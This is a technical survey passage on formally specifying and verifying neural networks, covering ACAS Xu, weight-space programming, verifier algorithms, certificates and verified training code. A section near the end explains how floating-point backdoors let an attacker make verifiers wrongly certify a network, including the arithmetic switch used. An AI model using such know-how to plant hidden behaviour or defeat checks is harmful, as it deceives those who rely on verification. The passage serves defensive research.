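The standard example of networks with a written specification comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It chooses between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, based on the position, heading and speed of another aircraft, the intruder. Its developers had computed this advice by solving an optimisation problem and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units, to replace the table. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each network scores the five options, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

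In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated ten properties of these networks and tested each with an algorithm that searches a whole region of inputs for a violation. If the algorithm finishes without finding one, it has proved that the property holds in that region.

| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" at most 1500 | 45 | Holds on 41, no answer on 4 |
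| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" never scores worst | 36 | Fails on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear" | 42 | Holds |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear" | 42 | Holds |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Holds |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" | 1 | Holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
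| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, last advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear" | 1 | Holds |

Each row stands for an exact formula. Property 5, for example, is:

if 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v₁ ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v₂ ≤ 400, then "strong right" has the lowest score

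Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the direction to the intruder, and ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own. Both angles are in radians. The aircraft's speed is v₁ and the intruder's is v₂, both in feet per second.

Appel and colleagues want specifications to be rich, two-sided, formal and live. The ten properties are formal and nearly live, because the algorithm works on the trained weights and anyone can rerun it after retraining. However, it ran out of time on 5 of the 171 checks, and its rounded arithmetic did not strictly guarantee its answers.

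The properties specify little of the networks' behavior. Property 7 covers the full range of inputs to one network, but it is one of those the algorithm couldn't settle. The other nine together cover less than 0.2% of any one network's input range by volume, and property 5 covers about six billionths. Volume is a crude measure, because the dangerous encounters may fill only a small part of the range, but a network could satisfy all nine and still give bad advice almost everywhere.

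They are not two-sided either. The networks' users need to know that an aircraft following the advice will avoid collisions, but Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work.

When a property failed, someone had to decide whether the network or the property was wrong. Property 8 failed on an input where the network contradicted the original table, and retraining was meant to fix this. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but this turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away. Galois reports similar conversations with clients who, when told that their system departs from its specification, answer, "Oh, huh, that doesn't matter".

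The table comes much closer to a full specification than the ten properties do. It exists because ACAS Xu needed learning only to store the advice in less memory, not to work out what the advice should be. The table is still an imperfect standard, because the networks also give advice for situations between its entries and sometimes outperform it.

Local robustness does worse on the four demands. It is formal, and at a chosen input it is live. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network. At three of them the best advice stayed the same under every change of up to 0.1, while at the other two they could show this only for changes of up to 0.025. But a car's camera will almost never take exactly the same picture twice, so nobody downstream can build a proof on what happens around a few test images. Seshia and colleagues, in their survey, suggest defining robustness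 over scenes instead of pixels:

if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

In this formula, s and s′ describe the cars, people and road in view, and R turns such a description into an image. The formula is closer to the information the rest of the car needs, but it requires R to produce images that match what the camera would record.

### Specifying the whole system

Seshia and colleagues had already proposed a way out in 2016: specify the whole system, or at least a larger part of it that people can describe precisely, and leave the learned component without a formal specification. For a self-driving car, the requirement could be:

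at all times, if the car is moving, then its distance to any object is greater than Δ

The formula has no terms for pedestrians or images. They think a "likely specification" inferred from the component's behaviour could be enough for testing the component on its own.

This settles what to prove, but the proof must still rely on some fact about the detector, because a car that can't detect obstacles will hit them. A large system has to be verified piece by piece, as seL4 was, and Seshia and colleagues acknowledge in their later survey that this is hard when one piece has no specification.

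Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, found a way to calculate the missing specification. In their example, an aircraft steers itself along a taxiway, using a camera and a network that estimates its position. They call the controller and the aircraft's motion M, which standard tools can analyse. The camera and the network form the other part, N. From M and a safety property P, such as staying on the taxiway, their algorithm computes the weakest assumption A, for which:

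N satisfies A if and only if M and N together satisfy P

The algorithm finds A by searching for every way M could reach an unsafe state and working backwards to the sequences of estimates that would lead there. Ruling these out leaves a state machine of permitted sequences. For example, A might allow the network to misjudge the position once near the edge of the taxiway, but not twice in a row. Any network that satisfies A is safe in this system, while one that violates it can steer the aircraft off the taxiway.

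So a learned component can have an exact specification for one property of one system, even when nobody can define its task. But it is hard to prove that the weights meet that specification. A compares the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position, so a proof would have to describe every image the camera might take from each position, in any weather and light. This is the same difficulty as in the pedestrian problem, and Păsăreanu and colleagues call the check infeasible.

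They suggest using A during operation instead, as the check in a runtime guard. The guard doesn't have access to the true position, so they compute a second version of A that refers only to the estimates. This version permits a sequence only if the aircraft is certain to stay safe, so it also blocks some harmless sequences. This can work for the aircraft because its movements follow from where it started and how the controller responded to each estimate, but nobody can work out a pedestrian's position that way.

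*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the strict assumption with probabilities. For each true position, the model gives the probability of each estimate the network might produce, and the analysis treats each environmental condition as a separate scenario of fixed length. For Boeing's taxiing network, the analysis assesses how likely the aircraft is to stray too far from the centreline. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the model.

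### Writing weights from a specification

One can also produce weights from a specification. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Towell and Shavlik, who in 1994 compiled rules into a network's starting weights and then trained it. Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Later, ALTA added loops, and TracrBench used a language model to write the RASP programs. Tracr shows that a network can implement a known program, but it needs that program as input.

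In the method known as weight-space programming, a language model works from a description of the task, and no training takes place. Its basic building blocks are simple. Most of these networks use the function relu(z) = max(0, z). If a taxi's fuel is a whole number, then

relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4)

is 1 when there are at least 4 units of fuel and 0 otherwise. One more unit can combine several such tests into an "and". A rule like "with a passenger and at least 4 units of fuel, drive on" therefore takes only a handful of weights.

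Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write 15 networks from plain-language specifications. For each task the model wrote a short Python program that set every weight. Twelve of the networks are provably exact on every input in a stated domain, including these:

| Task | Weights | Domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 177 | All graphs with edge lengths 1 to 5 | Exact up to distance 4,096 |
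| Routing of network addresses | 1,320 | All 2³² addresses | Exact |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 8,840 | 327,680 inputs | Exact |
| Day of the week | 19,207 | All dates from 1600 to 2399 | Exact after one fix |
| Card-number checksum | 31,298 | All 10¹⁶ card numbers | Exact |
| Detecting check in chess | 194,618 | Boards with one white king, kings apart | Exact |

A thirteenth network, for income tax, stays within $1.90 of the correct amount. The remaining two have tasks with no exact answer.

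The proofs also cover the arithmetic of the running network. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that conclusions about neural networks are irrelevant if they rest on exact arithmetic, because computers round. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deal with this by keeping most weights to small whole numbers or short binary fractions. The usual 32-bit format holds every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If the absolute values of the terms a unit adds sum to no more than 2²⁴, measured in the smallest step the layer uses, no rounding occurs, whatever the order of addition. For other weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a bound on the rounding error.

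The proof for the checksum network needs only 145 cases, rather than one for each of 10¹⁶ numbers, because the hidden units all work from the same total of the digits, which can take only 145 values. This is the kind of structure that made seL4 provable, and the network has it because whoever wrote the weights built it in. Ordinary training on the same architecture, with 10.2 million examples, reached 49–51% accuracy, no better than guessing. Training works better on some other tasks, and one trained network learned to check Sudoku grids perfectly.

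Tests alone would have missed some faults. The shortest-path network passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but the proof shows that it fails at distance 4,097. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues altered single weights, 567 of the changes broke exactness, and 20,000 random inputs failed to expose 42 of them.

They then generated 30 new specifications and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. On the first attempt, 25 of the resulting networks were provably exact, and the other five, all for tax schedules, were within 11 cents at every whole dollar they tested. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, passed 23 of the 30.

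*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes a method in which a language model writes all the weights of an agent's policy network. The language model is given a formal model of the environment, a requirement, and the shape of the network. A program called Storm then calculates the probability that the policy meets the requirement, covering every state the policy can reach. If the probability is too low, the language model gets the result and tries again.

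The networks were tiny, with at most two hidden layers of 32 units, or about 1,600 weights, and the largest environment had 16,496 states. Gross ran two language models three times each on three tasks: crossing a slippery grid, driving a taxi, and trading stocks. All 18 first attempts achieved the highest possible probability of success. He then required the taxi to finish two jobs without carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel, and all six runs produced a policy that did so with probability 1.

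One of those six runs supports the case for specifying the whole system, because scoring the network on its own would have ranked an unsafe version above a safe one. The first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states, but it met the fuel requirement with probability 1 because the taxi never reached the states where the network was wrong. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to zero. Another round of feedback from Storm fixed the problem.

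The taxi policies also show that a requirement does not constrain behavior it doesn't cover. Gross tested six networks, designed for two jobs, on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. They could differ because the original requirement did not cover what happens after the second job.

Both papers show that weights can be derived from a specification for tasks that somebody can specify. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not certify any transformer or any network whose task lacks a precise definition, and they remark that an ordinary program is simpler for implementing a rule on its own. Writing a network's weights directly makes sense where the hardware accepts only networks, or where the network serves as an exact part of a larger learned model. Neither method lets anyone write the weights of a pedestrian detector and prove them correct.

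### Recovering a specification from trained weights

If nobody can write the specification in advance, people may still be able to read one off the trained network. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to extract a network's algorithm and turn it into verified code rests on this hope. Michaud and colleagues (2024) automatically extracted Python programs from small recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time. But they had trained those networks on simple algorithmic tasks, for which a programmer could have written the code directly. Related work makes the network easier to analyse from the start. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2025) trained networks to carry out algorithms in discrete steps and proved the trained models correct.

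For large models, the hope of giving trained weights a specification rests on interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. Anthropic's interpretability team had worked for years towards a complete account of models' mechanisms, breaking models into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team also sees more urgent uses for its tools, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

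Two leading teams have stopped treating full reverse-engineering as their main goal. Their decisions don't show that it is impossible, but a plan that depends on it has less support than it did in 2023. Partial explanations can help people find faults, but a refinement proof has to cover every behaviour, including those the explanation leaves out.

Even a complete account would describe what the network does without establishing what it should do. If a pedestrian detector ignores people in wheelchairs, an accurate description of its algorithm includes that fault, so the network satisfies the description despite the fault. The description would still be useful, because people could read it, object to it, and use it in proofs about the rest of the car. But since nobody could write down what counts as a pedestrian, they would have to judge the description against their own idea of one.

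### Must verified software match learned systems?

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified code can compete with networks where learning is strongest, and the results on networks whose weights are written rather than trained fit this view. Writing down an exact rule works better than learning it from examples when such a rule exists, as it does for card numbers, but nobody has one for recognising pedestrians.

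The best reply is to accept his prediction but deny that the verified part has to compete. It only has to enforce a safety property, which can be a much easier task than the one the network performs. The taxiing aircraft still needs its network to follow the centreline well, but the guard built from the weakest assumption doesn't have to interpret images. The choice of property can also make the task easier. A car that keeps its distance from every object doesn't have to tell a pedestrian from a statue. It only has to detect that something solid is there, which a ranging sensor can measure more directly than a camera.

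Guarding a network's outputs reduces performance. A cautious car may brake for a plastic bag, and a guard that blocks too many harmless outputs will keep an aircraft from taxiing. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose estimating this loss in advance by measuring how often a given network's outputs would violate the assumption. If violations are rare, the system keeps most of the benefit of learning, but if they are frequent, operators will want to switch the guard off, and the competitiveness objection applies again.

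The reply is weakest where safety depends on a judgement that nobody can define. On a narrow street, a car can't keep a large distance from everyone on the pavement and still move, so it has to judge whether a person at the kerb is about to step into the road.

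## If a specification exists, can a proof reach the deployed weights?

Suppose someone has written down a property that a trained network must have, as Katz and colleagues did for ACAS Xu. The weights are fixed numbers, so the network either has the property or doesn't. To prove that it does, a verifier must show that the property holds for every input in some region without testing each one.

### Bounds and cases

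A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how verifiers work:

    y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x),   for x between −1 and 1

When x is below 0, relu(x) is 0 and y equals x + 1. When x is above 0, x and relu(x) grow at the same rate, so y stays at 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1].

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, pushes ranges through the network one operation at a time. Here x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so relu(x + 1) does too, and relu(x) lies in [0, 1]. Their difference, y, therefore lies between 0 − 1 and 2 − 0, or in [−1, 2]. This range is a sound over-approximation, so it proves that y never exceeds 3, but it can't prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The range is too wide because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on x. For y to reach 2, the first term would have to be 2, which requires x = 1, and the second would have to be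 0, which requires x ≤ 0.

A verifier can recover the lost information by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Within each state the unit is linear, so the verifier can write its output as an expression in x. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so that unit needs no split. The other unit is uncertain, and the verifier splits at x = 0:

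| Case | relu(x + 1) | relu(x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | x + 1 | 0 | x + 1, which lies in [0, 1] |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x + 1 | x | 1 |

Together the cases give the exact range. This required the linear expressions as well as the splitting, because intervals alone would still give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2] when x ≥ 0.

Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce 2ᵏ. Thirty uncertain units already allow more than a billion cases, and if all 300 units in an ACAS Xu network were uncertain, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore try to avoid splitting. One way is to trap an uncertain unit between two straight lines. For x in [−1, 1] and any slope α between 0 and 1:

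αx ≤ relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

The upper line gives y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0. The lower line gives y ≤ (x + 1) − αx, which is never above 2 − α. This upper bound is 2 when α = 0 but 1 when α = 1, so setting the slope α to 1 gives the exact range without any split. α,β-CROWN, currently the most successful verifier, adjusts such slopes throughout a network to tighten the final bound.

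In larger networks, the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a 2021 textbook, warns that these bounding methods "can make stupid mistakes" because they over-approximate so much, though they work well in practice. The usual remedy is branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound, and if it is too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits one unit or one part of the input region and repeats the calculation on each half.

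### Why the general problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if someone can check a proposed solution quickly, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

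A small network can encode such a list. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes a single hidden unit:

relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

A 3-SAT formula can be encoded as a network whose inputs are the formula's variables. Each clause has a unit that outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Inputs can also be fractions between 0 and 1, so to exclude these the network computes a − relu(2a − 1) for each input a, which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. One output sums the clause units and another sums these terms. Some input makes both outputs 0 exactly when the clauses can all be true together. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does.

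This result is about the worst case, like the undecidability theorems for programs. A particular network may be much easier to verify, and experiments are needed to find out how much easier.

### What verifiers can do now

The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 have about 13,000 weights each, and the checks took anywhere from seconds to days. The same networks are now used routinely in an annual competition for verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. With a limit of 116 seconds for each check, three tools settled all 186 checks, and α,β-CROWN took only about two seconds for many of them.

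The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, up from 16 sets the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. These are its results on some of the sets:

| Networks | Weights | Property | Problems | Solved |
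|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 200 | 61.5% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Robustness, monotonicity, output range | 62 | 100% |
| Power flow in electrical grids | 4,000–680,000 | Limits on how far predictions break physical constraints | 69 | 98.6% |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 200 | 80% |
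| Database and video-streaming components | 33,000–37 million | Bounded error, monotonicity | 194 | 100% |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 | 100% |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times the size of the small transformers, yet the tool solved every VGG16 problem and failed on more than a third of the transformer ones. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel, which probably leaves few units uncertain. Transformers also multiply varying quantities together, and straight lines approximate products badly. The success rates are not directly comparable, because the people who proposed some of the problem sets had removed the easiest problems.

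Engineers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this reduces its accuracy. One set in the competition comes from six image classifiers trained this way. Two of them had to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. They classified about 57% of ordinary test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the answer both correct and robust for only about 35%. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, with more than 16 minutes allowed for each.

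### How far this is from a language model

Hatfield-Dodds called weights intractable even in models with a few billion parameters. VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million. Qwen3.8-27B, the open model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested on writing networks, has nearly 200 times as many, and the largest open models have around a trillion.

The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it accepts about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which only runs the model and checks its outputs must, in the worst case, try every prompt. To avoid this, the verifier needs a set of prompts with a compact description, such as all prompts that fit a pattern, and a way to reason about the whole set at once.

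If people understand how a network works, they may be able to prove things about it with much less calculation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this by proving lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. They compared 102 proof strategies across 151 random seeds and four values of K.

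The most direct strategy is to run the network on every possible list. For lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, this takes about 16.8 million runs and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism. For example, if the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it, the proof can establish each of those facts from the weights and combine them. But the mechanism only approximates what the weights compute, so the proof must assume the worst case for the part the mechanism doesn't explain, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

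Jason Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that more faithful accounts of its mechanism gave tighter bounds. Their main difficulty was noise with no visible structure. Each part of the network added a little, and a short proof had to treat all of it as harmful, so the losses compounded. A language model has many more parts where this can happen. The task, finding the largest of four numbers, also had a full specification because everyone agrees on the right answer.

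Later work applies proofs to real language models, but only near individual inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each of 60 prompts, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that slightly changing the numbers that represent each token would not change which token received the most attention. They succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other. Inspecting the heads on single inputs had not revealed this difference.

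They also report the first certificates that cover the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from input to output. These are weaker than a proof in two respects. First, the permitted variation in their calibration is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region contains no other sentence that a user could type. Second, the results for several layers rely on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor; a guaranteed bound exists but is much looser. On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample, whereas an extensive search found no counterexample in 90.9% of cases.

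Interpretability researchers often study a simpler stand-in for part of a model instead of the part itself. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove limits on how much the stand-in can differ from the original near a given sentence. Training the stand-in with the verifier in mind reduced one such limit by about 90%. They can prove such limits for single layers of GPT-2 and for stand-ins from a model with a billion weights, but their tools do not yet scale to a whole language model.

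One proposal is to prove properties of the model one block at a time. If every output that the proof allows for one block is among the inputs assumed for the next, the local proofs combine into a proof about the whole model. The layers of seL4 fit together in much the same way, but nobody designed the model's blocks to have convenient interfaces. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the assumed set of inputs was about five times too small.

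Better verifiers would not help where the property is false. When Ladner and Althoff paraphrased text by replacing a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 predicted a different next token for 21% of the paraphrases, so no proof can show that it is robust to those changes. It is also unclear whether GPT-2 should be robust to them, because a different next token is often just as good.

Hatfield-Dodds is right about useful guarantees for the models he has in mind, since no method comes close to covering how a model with billions of weights behaves on every prompt it might receive. But his claim is too strong for weights in general, because verifiers handle networks of a few thousand to a few million weights well enough to be useful in a controller or a sensor, provided that someone can state the property and it concerns a manageable region of inputs.

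### Real numbers and deployed arithmetic

Most of these proofs are about a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. The order of operations then matters. In single precision, the standard 32-bit format:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0, working from left to right

2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1

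The order of addition can change a sum in 32-bit floating point because the format rounds numbers it can't hold, such as 2²⁴ + 1. Fast hardware adds many numbers in parallel and may do so in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

In 2021 two groups showed that an attacker could exploit rounding. Jia and Rinard searched for inputs at which a verifier had wrongly declared an ordinary trained network robust. They also constructed networks that produced wrong results from another type of verifier. Zombori and colleagues designed a network that caused large rounding errors in the verifier's solver, so the verifier wrongly declared the network robust. They could use this method to give any network a hidden backdoor, which is a behaviour that an attacker can trigger later. Adding very small random changes to the weights defeated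 their particular attack.

A verifier can guard against errors in its own arithmetic by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the resulting bounds are correct for the real-number network but may not hold for the deployed network, which is a different function.

Szász and colleagues demonstrated this with backdoors triggered by how the computer does arithmetic rather than by the input. For example, an attacker could build 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ into the network and use the result as a switch. In exact arithmetic the result is 1 and the network behaves well, but in single precision it is 0 and the network does whatever the attacker chose. A proof about real numbers can therefore be correct and still not cover the harmful behaviour. Other versions detect the order of operations, so using the same precision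 for verification and deployment does not prevent them. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

Only an attacker who can set the weights can plant these backdoors. For a network trained without tampering, the main danger is an input so close to a decision boundary that rounding can change the answer. Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which reordering the operations alone produced such errors.

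A proof about exact arithmetic carries over to the deployed network if it shows that the output clears its threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error. *Formal Verification is Overrated* therefore goes too far in calling proofs about exact arithmetic irrelevant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed such a margin for a network that reads Roman numerals. It uses weights such as 0.01, which have no exact binary form, but its outputs clear the threshold by 57 times the bound on the rounding error.

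Even so, their guarantees assume 32-bit arithmetic with standard rounding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list common settings that break them, including 16-bit formats, the reduced-precision mode of some graphics chips, and certain fast methods for processing images. One of their networks, which finds distances in a maze, is correct for up to 1.39 million steps in 32-bit arithmetic but only 684 in a 16-bit format. People usually run large models in 16 bits or fewer because it is faster and takes less memory, so this kind of proof is hardest to obtain for the largest models.

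The seL4 team faced a similar gap between their C code and the binary, and closed it by checking the compiler's output. For a network, a similar proof would have to cover the number format, the order of operations and the software that carries them out. Integer arithmetic with a fixed scale would make this easier, because its rounding error has a known limit.

### Certificates that others can check

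Verifiers are complicated programs, and they contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in the 2026 competition, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Some errors may have gone unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported that the property held for all 200 of the small vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN could prove it for only 123. ACT received full credit because the rules accept such an answer unless another tool produces a counterexample. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but ten of its answers on other sets were wrong. Ladner and colleagues note that the transformer set is poorly suited to exposing mistakes because its designers removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples.

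Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network on the input, although rounding complicates this. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. The organisers now run each counterexample in one fixed version of the software, and a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property without any tolerance.

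To make the opposite answer checkable, a verifier has to record its reasoning. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, work with certificates that consist of the tree of cases and a short calculation for each. The small network from earlier shows what such a certificate contains. To prove that y is always below 1.5, assume that y ≥ 1.5 and derive a contradiction in each case:

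- if x ≤ 0, then y = x + 1 ≤ 1, so 1.5 ≤ 1;
- if x ≥ 0, then y = (x + 1) − x = 1, so 1.5 ≤ 1.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a falsehood like 1.5 ≤ 1. The certificate lists the multipliers for that sum. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then computes the sums. It doesn't have to search, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

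A certificate also contains lemmas, bounds that the verifier worked out along the way. In the example, x ≥ −1 implies that the unit relu(x + 1) never needs a split. Verifiers record far more lemmas than the final argument uses, which makes certificates very large. Isac and colleagues work backwards from each contradiction, mark the lemmas it depends on, and delete the rest. They then look for unnecessary dependencies. Their best method made certificates 37–82% smaller on average, depending on the set of problems, and reduced checking time by 30–88%, but verification itself took 7–20% longer.

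The checker is still a program that someone has to trust. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. This let them prove the checker correct. Its arithmetic is also exact, so rounding can't make it accept a bad certificate.

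Certificate checking is the part of the verified-stack method that has carried over most directly to trained networks. It follows the pattern of Isabelle's small core and CompCert's verified checkers, and it works even for weights that nobody designed, because the checker needs only their values and the property. It also means that it doesn't matter how the verifier was written. Two researchers produced Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, in two months, mostly by having Claude write the code. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, but with certificates nobody would have to rely on that record.

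The competition does not yet require certificates, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal. Certificates don't make the search easier, and if a proof needs a billion cases, its certificate must cover them all. An exact checker also doesn't account for the difference between real-number and deployed arithmetic, unless the property includes a margin for rounding. Further training invalidates every certificate because it changes the weights.

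## Can the training process be specified and verified instead?

Nobody writes a trained network's weights, but people do write the program that trains it, so they can specify and verify that program like other software. It repeats one step many times. Given weights w, it calculates the loss L, a number that is lower when the network does better on the training examples. It then computes the gradient ∇L, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

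w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η sets the size of the step. "Verifying training" can mean proving any of three claims:

- correct code: the program computes the update that the mathematics prescribes;
- bounded error: with high probability, the trained model's error rate on new examples stays below some limit;
- provenance: these weights came from this procedure and this dataset.

None of these properties implies another. Correct training code can produce a bad model if the data is bad, and a model's low error rate does not show how it was trained.

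### Does the code compute the right update?

Mistakes in gradient code are hard to notice because training often still works, only less well. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean, which is both a theorem prover and a programming language. They illustrate the method with the function log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer believes its slope is 1/(1 + eˣ) and tries to prove it. Lean reduces the claim to:

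1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is false, and the right-hand side is the correct formula. A test at x = 0 would have missed the mistake, because both sides equal 1/2 there.

Certigrad handles networks that make random choices as they compute, so one run gives only a noisy gradient. Its main theorem states that the noise averages out:

average of the computed gradients = gradient of the average loss

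Selsam and colleagues proved this for a simple, slow program, then wrote a faster one and proved that the two agree. The second proof exposed two mistakes in the faster program. Both proofs assume real-number arithmetic, but to run Certigrad they switched to floating-point numbers and an unverified matrix library. Certigrad trained a small network on handwritten digits as well as Google's TensorFlow did, but took 7% longer for each pass through the data.

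*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the components of current networks. It proves that backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gives the exact derivative of any network built from operations whose own derivatives are correct. It also defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in Lean, but one stage of training a small controller took about 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. TorchLean can call fast code for graphics processors instead, but then its users must assume that this code agrees with the theorems.

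Large models add another source of error, because a framework must divide each update among thousands of processors. If it leaves out one exchange of gradients, the loss may keep falling while part of the model learns from wrong numbers. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies translation validation, checking each plan that the framework produces against the model's single-processor definition. It cuts both into stages and uses a solver to show that the stages match. It also shrinks the arrays of numbers, relying on a proof by Lu and colleagues that agreement on small arrays implies agreement on large ones. Checking a plan for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 8,192 processors took 8 hours. The tool caught all 14 real bugs that the team recreated.

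Their proof also assumes exact real-number arithmetic, so two plans that pass can still produce different weights. *AutoParallel* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps under plans that differ only in the order of their additions. The starting weights and data were the same, but the losses differed by about 0.8% on average over the last 100 steps.

Many faults lie outside the update. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests that Amazon uses on its training runs. In two months the tests found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent. The tests check, for example, whether the model learns from the intended parts of each conversation and whether the exported model is the one that was trained. Verifying the update would not catch a loss that counts the wrong words, because the program would still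 compute the exact gradient of that loss.

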